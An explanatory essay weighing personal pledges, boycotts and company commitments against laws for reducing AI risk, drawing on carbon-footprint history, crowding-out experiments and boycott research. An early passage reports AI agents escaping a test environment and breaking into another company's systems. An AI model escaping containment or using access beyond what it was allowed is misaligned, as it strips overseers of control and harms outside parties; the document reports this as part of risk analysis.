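# Individual Pledges and Structural Levers in Reducing AI Risk

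## Personal conduct and binding rules: the two approaches

People who want to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to favour one of two approaches. Some rely on personal conduct, such as a customer cancelling a subscription, a scientist declining to build a dangerous system or an employee signing a letter. Others rely on binding rules, such as laws, treaties, licences and court orders, which apply to a company whether or not it agrees. The disagreement is older than AI, and climate campaigners have had much the same argument over the personal carbon footprint. It is especially sharp with AI because a few companies and governments make most of the decisions that create the risks, and most people who worry about those risks work for none of them.

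### Which risks, and who creates them

Much of the worry concerns loss of control over AI systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines this as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, was responding to an incident that summer. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Can Say No?* by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping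 this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems.

Misuse is a separate danger, since the system does what its user wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, documents scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content, as well as cyberattacks by criminal groups and state-linked attackers. In 2025 several developers also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Military and surveillance use raises a related problem. The user is a government, and a system can harm people by working as intended, for instance when it helps choose targets or watch a population.

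There are few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because the work is so expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The small number of developers was evident on one Saturday in September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Governments hold much of the remaining power, because they buy these systems and can regulate or forbid them.

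### From a promise to a law

A pledge is a person's public or private promise to do or refuse something, and nobody can enforce it. A graduate student who vows never to work on autonomous weapons but takes a job working on them five years later faces no penalty worse than embarrassment. A conditional pledge takes effect only if a stated number of other people make it too, as when a customer agrees to cancel a subscription once 100,000 others have agreed to do the same.

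A company commitment is a promise that a company makes about its own conduct and can withdraw without anyone else's agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is an example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it is not legally binding.

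A structural lever is a mechanism that changes the rules or incentives for everyone it covers, whether or not they agree. For example, companies must obey the European Union's AI Act in the European market even if they dislike it. Some laws of this kind apply only to models or developers above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, to spare small developers the burden.

Personal pledges are the least enforceable, company commitments are slightly more enforceable, and laws are the most. Rosenbacke and colleagues place contracts between commitments and laws. A laboratory could sign a contract that gives an outside body the power to stop a deployment, and a court could enforce it, but the contract would not bind rivals that had not signed.

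Company commitments rank above pledges mainly because outsiders can check a handful of companies more easily than thousands of individuals. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke eight commitments that companies began making in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was a mediocre 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A zero may only mean that a company published nothing, since most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish. But publishing nothing is still a weakness when a promise carries no penalty and nobody monitors it.

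### Why companies that want to slow down keep racing

If the heads of the biggest laboratories all want a slower pace, why do they not slow down? The usual answer is that they face a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted together, but each does better by not acting, whatever the others do.

Suppose ten equal companies share a market, and each earns 10 units of profit when all develop AI slowly. A company that races takes half a unit of profit from each company that does not. It also raises the risk of a disaster, and that added risk costs each of the ten companies, including the racer, 1 unit.

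- If all ten go slowly, each has 10.
- If all ten race, nobody takes business from anyone, the risk costs each company 10, and each is left with 0.
- If one company races while nine go slowly, it gains 4.5 in business, loses 1 to risk and ends with 13.5.
- If one company slows down while nine race, it loses 4.5 in business and 9 to risk and ends with −3.5, when racing would have left it at 0.

A company gains 3.5 more by racing than by going slowly, whatever the other nine do. So all ten race, and each ends up worse off than if all had gone slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap, in which companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep roughly the same positions relative to one another. If a law fines every racing company 4 units, going slowly becomes the better choice whatever the others do. All ten then go slowly, each returns to a payoff of 10, and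 none is fined.

The laboratories could in theory slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stand in the way. Existing spending commitments add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The same reasoning led more than 1,200 AI company employees to ask the US government for help in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

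The ten-company example leaves out real companies' ability to watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

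The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm gains by abandoning alone. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms pace themselves without government intervention. (Likewise, in the ten-company example, if each racer's added risk lowered every company's payoff by more than 4.5 units, a company would gain by slowing down even if no other did.) In between, two firms with the same interests can end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other.

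A credible public promise could plausibly do the most good in that middle range, by changing what rivals expect. But Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new systems for a while before deployment, a firm that stops pacing can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their model has only two firms, and ten would presumably find it harder to monitor one another.

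Some researchers doubt that the race is a collective action problem. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that if the first to reach advanced AI gains a decisive advantage, a company or state that expects to win may prefer the race to any shared restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) doesn't serve even the racer, because it raises the risks for everyone and makes opponents more likely to race too. A company's choice therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to win and how badly it thinks a disaster would hurt it. Rules can change the payoffs whatever companies believe, while an appeal to conscience has to change those beliefs.

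### What a single act adds

An individual's refusal or boycott can have less effect than it first appears. Replacement is the part of a refusal's effect that is lost because someone else does the work. If an engineer turns down a job and the laboratory hires the next candidate, the laboratory loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed. Offset is the part of a boycott's effect that is lost because others buy more or because the boycotter spends the money at a similar company.

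An act is pivotal when it brings a group to the number needed for a result, like casting the deciding vote for a bill. Most acts in a large group are not pivotal, but a small chance of tipping a very large outcome can still be worth a modest sacrifice.

People can object to an organisation by leaving it (exit) or by staying and speaking up (voice). Anthropic had an example of each in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, stayed and publicly put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. The laboratory heads endorsed a slower pace within days of Coxon's resignation. The timing suggests some influence but does not prove it, because pressure had been building since the summer.

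Crowding out happens when a small personal step lowers a person's support for a stronger public measure. Someone who cancels a subscription, for example, may feel they have done their share. Something similar may happen in politics. After the White House Accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the accord, called it only "a start".

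### The best case for each approach

The first argument for personal conduct is that people can act today, without waiting for legislation. American AI legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That may change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may still resist.

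Personal acts can also show sincerity. Listeners have more reason to believe a person's concern when that person has given up a good job over it. A few such acts can also influence companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward. This is weak evidence, because he runs the company that benefits from the story and gives no figures, but it is plausible that companies would respond this way where skilled staff are scarce.

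Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the banks themselves, and only later did statute make it binding. Because the list includes only mechanisms that came into use, it doesn't show how many such first steps failed, which is what someone considering one would most want to know.

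The case for rules is that they also bind those who would never volunteer. In the ten-company example, when nine conscientious companies slow down, the tenth gains 4.5 units. Asking people to be better does not restrain the tenth company, which sets the pace. Karpf (2026) also argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company currently winning the race should not be the one to police it, even if Amodei, who runs that company, is genuinely concerned.

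Rules also have drawbacks. A government can regulate only within its borders, but AI developers compete across them. Critics warn that regulation could protect established firms from newcomers. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Rules are still the better way to stop a race, and personal conduct seems most useful as a way to get them written.

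### Four questions for any case

Whether a particular act worked, from a cancelled subscription to a statute, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Who must act, and how many of them?** A boycott may need millions of customers. A law needs a majority of legislators, and a treaty may need only a few governments. A small number is not always easier to reach, since the few may be the very people who gain from the race.
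2. **What can those who do not join still do?** Replacement and offset belong here, and so does the tenth company. If the people outside an agreement can undo its effect, its success depends on them.
3. **What did the act change, compared with what would have happened anyway?** Companies sometimes promise what they already do. Wang and colleagues' scores cannot separate a practice that a commitment caused from one that a company would have adopted regardless, and for that reason they recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.
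4. **What keeps the change in force?** Enforceable rules do not always last longer. President Biden's executive order on AI imposed mandatory requirements, and the next administration rescinded it. The voluntary commitments that companies had made to Biden's White House stayed formally in place.

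## The carbon footprint and the question of who is responsible

For two decades, the argument among climate campaigners over personal conduct and binding rules has centred on the carbon footprint, the greenhouse gas emissions that a person's way of life causes. The idea came from academic ecology, but an oil company popularised it, and critics have criticised it for that ever since. People who ask whether AI users should feel guilty about their prompts often have this history in mind.

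### From ecology to advertising

*Are You a Climate Culprit?* (Clayton, 2023) traces the carbon footprint to the "ecological footprint", which William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed at the University of British Columbia in the early 1990s. They compared the demands that a person, city, company or country makes on nature with the planet's capacity to regenerate. Carbon was only one part of the calculation. It gained prominence after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gases, in 1997, but Wackernagel recalls that people's eyes still glazed over when he raised the subject at social functions.

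In July 2000 John Browne, then chief executive of BP, launched a $200 million campaign to present the company as moving "beyond petroleum". BP's advertising agency, Ogilvy & Mather, pitched a calculator that people could use to work out their own carbon footprints, and BP's health and safety department supplied the data. BP's press advertisement *What on earth is a carbon footprint?* (2004) explained that everyone has a footprint, and that activities such as doing the laundry and driving children to school contribute to it. BP's *Your carbon footprint* (2006) used mowing the lawn and vacuuming as examples. Both advertisements sent readers to a website where they could measure their household's footprint and see how BP was reducing its own.

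Nearly 300,000 people completed BP's calculator in 2004, according to *The i-frame and the s-frame* by the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023). Campaigners, media organisations and government agencies then built calculators of their own. Google searches for "carbon footprint" had barely registered before BP's advertisements, but by 2008 they sometimes scored near the top of Google's popularity scale. The campaign won Ogilvy a gold Effie, a leading advertising prize, in 2007.

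It is uncertain whether BP coined the phrase "carbon footprint". Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's climate messaging, said on WBUR's *How Big Oil helped push the idea of a carbon footprint* (2023) that BP "seemingly coined" it, or at least popularised it, while spending more than $100 million a year on its rebranding from 2004 to 2006. National Geographic's *What is a carbon footprint* reports a claim that BP's carbon footprint calculator was the first, but does not confirm it.

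### What BP intended

BP's campaign is well documented. The Webby Awards' *BP Carbon Footprint Calculator* (2007), for example, credits Ogilvy's Chicago office. There is much less evidence that the calculator was a deliberate attempt to move blame from oil companies to their customers, as critics often claim. A former account executive told Clayton that the agency wanted people to talk about how BP was confronting climate change, which no other oil company was doing, and that the work felt "exciting and revolutionary". BP's spokesman, Josh Hicks, told Clayton that the company has neither documents nor people who can explain why it created the campaign.

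Accounts of BP's motives are inferences. Benjamin Franta, who heads the Climate Litigation Lab at Oxford, sees a standard "blame the consumer" defence, which he says tobacco, lead paint and opioid companies also used. Wackernagel believes that BP twisted his work to stop being a target. BP's later conduct lends these readings some support. In 2021 the staff of a US House committee reported that only 2.3% of BP's capital spending between 2010 and 2018 went to low-carbon investments, and that BP had lobbied extensively for its drilling and tax interests but hardly at all for the Paris climate agreement, which it said it supported.

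But that record fits about as well with a company that simply wanted to look greener than its rivals, which would also have advertised a calculator. BP's advertisements also mentioned its own emissions, which would be an odd choice in a campaign meant purely to distract from them. BP probably wanted a better reputation and found household footprints an easy way to get one, with shifting blame as either a second aim or a welcome side effect. It continued to promote the idea, later publishing a new calculator and inviting people on Twitter to "share your pledge today", according to Mother Jones' *Why Do Oil Companies Care So Much About Your Carbon Footprint*.

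The dispute about blame is partly about how emissions are counted. Clayton cites an estimate that 108 fossil fuel and cement producers release nearly 70% of global carbon emissions. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, cite another, that 80% of carbon dioxide emissions occur because of consumer demand. Both can be true because the same emissions can be attributed to producers or to consumers. For example, the emissions from a litre of petrol can be assigned to the oil company that sold it or to the driver who burned it.

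Who should act depends on who can change the outcome and how hard that would be for them, which neither percentage measures. A driver with no bus service, for example, can change very little. Wackernagel would drop the word "responsible" altogether and say only that agriculture emits 11% of carbon dioxide, because he thinks the moral argument delays fixing the problem.

### Changing the players or changing the rules

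Chater and Loewenstein used the BP story to criticise their own profession. They call a policy "i-frame" if it helps individuals choose better within the existing rules, and "s-frame" if it changes the rules themselves. An electricity bill that compares a household's consumption with its neighbours' is i-frame, while a carbon tax, like structural levers generally, is s-frame. The label depends on whose behaviour is in question. A ban on cigarette displays is i-frame for smokers, who can still buy cigarettes, but s-frame for shopkeepers, who have to comply with it.

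Both men spent much of their careers on i-frame policies, and they now think these achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that design light-touch prompts for government. The average effect was 1.4%, against 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals. Selective publication accounts for about 70% of the gap.

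Even a nudge that changes people's choices can have little overall effect. When Swiss suppliers enrolled customers in a more expensive green electricity tariff by default, more than 85% of individuals kept it for years. But the switch mostly redirected existing green power to these customers, leaving less for everyone else, and did not immediately increase production. Other people's purchases can partly offset a boycott in a similar way.

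Chater and Loewenstein's more serious charge is against companies. In their account, a company that profits from the current rules uses advertising to present a social problem as a matter of personal responsibility. Behavioural scientists then devise ways to help individuals cope, and politicians hope these will spare them from having to impose a tax or a ban. The results disappoint, and the company meanwhile lobbies over the rules because it knows they matter most. Food companies, for example, stress exercise and willpower while lobbying over food law. Chater and Loewenstein attribute this to a system that all but requires executives to promote their companies' interests, rather than to unusual greed.

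Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, called this a "conspiracy theory" in his reply, *The real world of policymaking*. He had worked on well over 2,000 US regulations and knew of no case in which an i-frame measure had stopped a stronger one. He thought it more plausible that small measures alert officials to a problem and so build support for larger ones. He also doubted that BP's footprint campaign was to blame for the lack of a carbon tax in the United States.

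Chater and Loewenstein answered that other senior policymakers had told them of cases where the promise of a nudge did weaken support for reform, so the evidence on both sides is recollection. They also said that they had never considered crowding out a leading cause of inaction on climate, since commercial and political forces matter far more. This is a large concession, because it makes BP's campaign at most a minor contributor, of unknown size, to the failure to tax carbon. They still claimed that companies promote personal responsibility as a substitute for regulation, and on this point their argument is the stronger one. Political scientists widely accept that interest groups fight over rules, and the same pattern of advertising recurs in their cases on food, pensions and plastic waste.

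Others objected to choosing between the two frames. The psychologists Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen pointed out that rules often fail if individuals do not cooperate. Vancouver banned food waste from garbage bins in 2015, but years later residents were still throwing a good deal of it there. Moving compost bins closer to people's doors substantially raised composting rates. Madva, Brownstein and Kelly argued in *It's always both* that changing systems requires changing individuals, and vice versa. Chater and Loewenstein agreed that a society needs both, and said their worry was about people who offer i-frame measures instead of s-frame ones.

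### Does a small step weaken support for a large one?

Loewenstein and two colleagues tested this in six experiments published in 2019. Participants imagined they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In the early experiments, some could adopt only the tax. Others could also adopt a nudge, with or without the tax, that would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. In later experiments, everyone considered both measures, and the researchers varied which came first. The table gives the share who supported the carbon tax.

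| Experiment | Participants | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also on offer, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, brief description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, tax described as costly to households | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 2, green electricity nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 2, pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 3B, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
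| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The pension row rules out a simple dislike of adopting two policies at once, because a nudge reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem. Expertise did not prevent the effect, since more than half of the alumni who took part had held jobs that influenced public policy. Considering the tax first did not change support for the nudge.

The pooled effect across the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. The drops in both versions of experiment 1B and in experiment 4 were not statistically significant on their own.

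Experiment 4 also suggests a remedy. When participants learned that the green nudge would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge barely changed. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well. Apparently people were glad to believe that a painless measure would be enough, and stopped believing it once they learned how small its effect was.

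These participants made hypothetical choices, and the alternative was a mild government policy rather than something they had done themselves. Seth Werfel's study in Japan comes closer to testing the effect of personal action. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the country ran a national drive to save electricity. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that Werfel asked about 12,000 people about a higher carbon tax. Half also received a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they took, and that half was about 13% less likely to support the tax.

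Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with one very easy action on it had no effect. But people who ticked a box to say that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the drop was largest among those who cared most about the environment.

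Werfel randomised who got the checklist, and the two groups had presumably saved about the same amount of energy. He therefore measured only the effect of being reminded of saving energy just before a question about tax, not the effect of saving it. He said that it would be "way too strong" to apply the findings to committed environmentalists who campaign for government action.

*Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a similar experiment in farming, where thinking about low-cost measures also reduced support for national climate policy.

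Sparkman and colleagues tested when the effect appears. They recruited 3,373 adults from 13 US states and the District of Columbia and analysed the answers of 3,182. One group ticked off which of 13 common energy-saving actions they took, as participants in Japan had. A second group did the same and then wrote a sentence or two on how those actions related to their values. A third group did neither. The researchers then described a state carbon tax of $50 a ton, either as a charge on polluting industries or as a cost to individuals of around $60 a month.

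The checklist lowered support only when the tax fell on individuals and participants had not connected their actions to their values. Those who had made the connection became more supportive, even of a tax that would cost them money. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, so it could have detected a crowding-out effect as large as the one Loewenstein's group found. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country, which may have contributed to the more hopeful result.

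Three meta-analyses pool studies of how one green action affects the next. Chater and Loewenstein rely on Maki and colleagues (2019), who found that green behaviour slightly reduces support for policy, though it strengthens people's intentions to do more. Zhao and Chen cite Geiger and colleagues (2021), who found no consistent effect across behaviours and intentions, and Kumar and colleagues (2023), who found positive effects more often than negative ones. Only the Maki result on policy support bears directly on crowding out. Zhao and Chen also point to England's charge on plastic bags, which increased support for other charges on waste. As Chater and Loewenstein replied, that charge is itself a rule, so the example shows one law making the next more popular.

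Crowding out is real but usually small, and campaigners can avoid it. It appears when people count up what they have already done, or see a painless alternative, just before someone asks them to make a sacrifice. It shrinks or reverses when they treat the action as part of who they are, or learn how little the alternative achieves. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly recommends presenting each action as a step towards a larger goal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from survey answers given minutes after a prompt, which are very different from votes in a legislature. Outside the laboratory, people who take personal action for the environment are more likely to support climate policy, even after adjusting for their politics. This doesn't prove that one causes the other, but we wouldn't expect it if crowding out were strong.

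### The energy cost of a prompt

The footprint argument has returned with AI, almost unchanged. The host of a KQED programme describes friends who refuse to use ChatGPT or Claude for environmental reasons, especially for trivial requests such as a packing list, and suspects that this is "beside the point".

Estimates of the carbon footprint of a prompt vary widely. Masley, in *For the climate, little things don't add up*, puts 100 ChatGPT prompts at 28 grams of carbon dioxide, or about 0.3 grams each, including training and hardware. Matthew Roling, a climate specialist at Northwestern University, gives about five grams per query in Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), some 18 times as much. Some of this variation reflects real differences between queries. In an *MIT Technology Review* analysis quoted on the website glia.ca, James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart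 (2025) explain that one query can be thousands of times more energy-intensive than another, depending on the model, the type of output, the local grid and the time of day. They add that much of the process remains secret.

The disagreement hardly matters for ordinary chat. By Roling's figures, the average American causes about 20 tons of carbon dioxide a year, or about 55 kilograms a day. A hundred prompts would add about 0.05% to that daily total on Masley's estimate and 0.9% on Roling's. Roling points out that a hamburger causes as much carbon as hundreds of queries. Neither estimate covers AI agents that work on a task for hours, so some heavy users in 2026 will have larger footprints than these sums suggest.

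Masley estimated that AI as a whole caused about 0.07% of global carbon dioxide emissions in 2024. *The Impact of AI on Global Energy, Emissions, Water Use, and More* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026) puts it at about 1.2% of all greenhouse gas emissions in 2026. The industry built rapidly between those years, but growth explains only part of the gap because the two estimates also count different things. Roling notes that data centres already use 4.4% of US electricity, a share that forecasters expect to triple by 2028, and that several technology companies have retreated from their emission targets. He concludes that companies and regulators should bear the responsibility, for instance through disclosure and efficiency standards, and that businesses buying AI services in bulk can press suppliers to use cleaner power.

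Masley disputes the slogan that little things add up, arguing that an activity that makes up a ten-thousandth of one person's emissions will make up roughly a ten-thousandth of everybody's, however many people give it up. He compares Kate, one of 500 people whose year of work keeps a nuclear power station open for another ten years, with Bob, who goes vegan for a year, and Freddy, who gives up a habit of 2,000 prompts a day. Masley credits Kate with 70,000 tonnes of avoided carbon dioxide, Bob with 0.4 and Freddy with 0.2.

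Kate's figure assumes that her committee succeeds and that the station would have closed without it. But even if the committee had only a 1% chance of making the difference, her expected contribution would be 700 tonnes, 1,750 times Bob's. Masley also worries that campaigners who talk about chatbot prompts waste a rare chance to discuss climate change, since only 23% of Americans say they have thought a lot about it.

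Unlike in the BP case, the pressure on individual AI users seems to come mainly from other users and critics, not from a company advertising campaign. Pixel Envy's *The Carbon Footprint Sham* compares the BP episode with recent coverage of AI's energy use and notes with relief that most of the articles avoid blaming individuals.

### From emissions to catastrophic risk

The footprint argument has also spread to AI's other harms. Heilweil, in *Why avoiding AI is not a viable solution*, describes people who refuse to use AI to protect their privacy or their ability to think, and thinks that refusal alone will not restrain AI companies. These companies sell heavily to businesses and governments, and search engines and phones increasingly have AI built in, so for many people an employer or a service provider will decide whether they use it. She compares giving up AI to giving up meat or switching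 off the lights, which she thinks helps, "but not enough".

Even that comparison is too generous for catastrophic risk. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide everyone has emitted, so a person who emits one tonne less prevents one tonne's worth of warming, whatever anyone else does. The benefit is far too small to notice, but it is proportional to the cut.

Unlike carbon emissions, the risk of losing control over an AI system would come mainly from a few decisions to train or release very capable systems. Suppose there are five such decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one of the five developers holds back and no rival takes its place, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. In this calculation, a person who sends no chatbot prompts for a year does not change the risk.

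Users can still influence those decisions through what they pay, but only weakly. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The AI surge* reports that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon planned to spend $660 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment during 2026. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, or about one part in 2.75 billion of that sum.

The argument that one customer's private abstention might be pivotal works only if a training run depends on what subscribers pay. Investors supply much of the money in advance because they expect future profits. According to the same report, Nvidia, Amazon and SoftBank agreed to put a combined $110 billion into OpenAI, which had about $1.4 trillion in spending obligations over eight years. Cancellations would change decisions about training only if they were numerous or conspicuous enough to worry such investors, so one person quietly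 giving up a chatbot would not change them.

Some other AI harms do grow with use, as climate harm does. More prompts produce more emissions, and if Heilweil's interviewees are right, people lose more of their skills as they hand more work over to a machine. The harm from misuse is not proportional to use, because one malicious user with a capable enough system could do enormous damage that millions of harmless users could not prevent by abstaining.

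The climate case does carry over to AI in that blame and attention can move from companies to their customers. Heilweil notes that some firms already sell products to people who dislike AI, which turns an objection to the industry into another consumer preference.

The closest match to the crowding-out experiments, though, is a voluntary company commitment such as the White House Accord. In Loewenstein's experiments, a mild public measure offered as a painless alternative reduced support for a tax, even though participants could have had both. No experiment described here asked about AI laws, so it is a guess that company promises have the same effect. But supporters of a law can easily try the remedy, which is to say plainly how little such promises bind anyone.

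Personal refusal may carry less of this danger than its critics suppose. Heilweil reports that some people now treat not using AI as a "green flag" on dating profiles, a sign of good character. She is sceptical of such displays of purity, but Sparkman and colleagues found that people who tied their small actions to their values became more willing to accept a costly law. Someone who gives up chatbots on principle may therefore be more willing to support regulation than someone who treats giving them up as one more task to complete.

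## What ethical buying and boycotts have achieved

Besides quietly giving up a product, customers can pay extra for goods made responsibly, or join an organised boycott and tell the company why. People did both long before AI, and researchers have checked the results against sales records. Ethical labels increase sales, though mostly when the labelled goods cost no more. Boycotts rarely reduce sales for long, but companies give in to them more often than you would expect from the sales figures.

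### What shoppers say and what they buy

Shoppers often say they would pay more for ethical goods than they actually do, a difference researchers call the attitude-behaviour gap. In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee, whose growers receive a guaranteed minimum price. Yet in 2011 Americans spent less than $5 per person on all Fair Trade goods. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) cite both figures in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* and suspect that some respondents gave the answer that made them look good.

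Low spending on Fair Trade goods may reflect limited stock in shops rather than hypocrisy. The three researchers therefore ran an experiment in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They put a small Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees, a French roast and a blend. The comparison label was the same size and colour but gave only the supplier's brand name, so that any difference in sales would come from the message. Each store had one label for four weeks and the other for the next four. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two coffees by about 10%.

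They then raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign saying that the higher price supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast, normally $11.99, barely moved, while sales of the blend, normally $10.99, fell by 30%. Buyers of the blend had reacted about as sharply to ordinary price changes without the message, so the label did not make them noticeably more willing to pay. The French roast result is more encouraging but imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a 13% fall to an 18% rise in sales.

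An earlier experiment by Hiscox, in a New York store, appears to show even stronger demand for ethical goods. Sales of goods with a fair-labour label rose by about 10%, and by 16 to 33% when the store also charged 10 to 20% more for them. But shoppers seldom buy more of something because its price has risen, and Hainmueller and colleagues (Hiscox among them) later wrote that the design could not separate the label's effect from other changes over the same period. Their coffee experiment is better evidence. Some shoppers will pay more for ethical goods, but many want them only at the same price.

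Shoppers see a label when they choose a product, but may never hear about a company's misconduct. In *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?*, Dube, Lee and Wang tracked visits to the shops of more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, after press reports of environmental, social or governance (ESG) failings. The average change was too small to distinguish from zero. Visits rose in the counties that cared least about ESG issues, and fell slightly in those that cared most before recovering within six weeks. Wang usually advises companies to wait for the criticism to pass, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness* (2026).

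Other studies find somewhat larger reactions. *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance* finds that store visits fall by about 1.2% in the month after an incident. Using barcode sales data, *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) finds that bad news significantly reduces demand, and that shoppers respond more to a firm's ratings in richer and more Democratic counties. Conway and Boxell's *Consuming Values* concludes that customers respond strongly enough to give profit-seeking firms a reason to take up social issues.

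These results conflict less than they seem to. A 1.2% loss for a month is real but minor, and sympathetic customers can react more strongly while the average stays near zero if other customers react the opposite way. Shoppers also have ordinary reasons not to react. *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where Their Mouths Are* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), which draws on a study of purchases after corporate scandals, notes that many customers never hear of the scandals, that switching may cost them something, and that thousands of such incidents come to light every year.

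### Why companies give in to boycotts

Lost sales therefore cannot explain most of the concessions that boycotters win. To find a better explanation, Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of publicly traded companies that national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies in his sample, 53 (37%) conceded to the boycotters' demands, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, more cautiously puts the rate in past studies at a quarter or more of prominent boycotts. Both figures leave out boycotts that no national newspaper covered, which presumably fail much more often.

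King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that press coverage best predicted whether a company would concede to a boycott, and that coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently declined. A fall in the share price also predicted concessions, but that link became negligible once King took coverage into account. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). He added that media attention predicts success better than either the number of people who sign a petition or the number who stop buying.

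Reporters may follow boycotts that already look likely to succeed. King reduced this problem by counting only articles that appeared before any concession, but he could not remove it because his study was observational.

Organisers can influence how much coverage a boycott gets. In King's 2011 analysis of 133 boycotts, those with a large campaigning organisation behind them received follow-up articles at more than ten times the rate of those run by informal groups. Celebrity support almost quadrupled coverage, and public demonstrations roughly doubled it. Newspapers also wrote more about boycotts of large firms, and over four times as much about boycotts of firms near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired companies as about boycotts of firms not on it.

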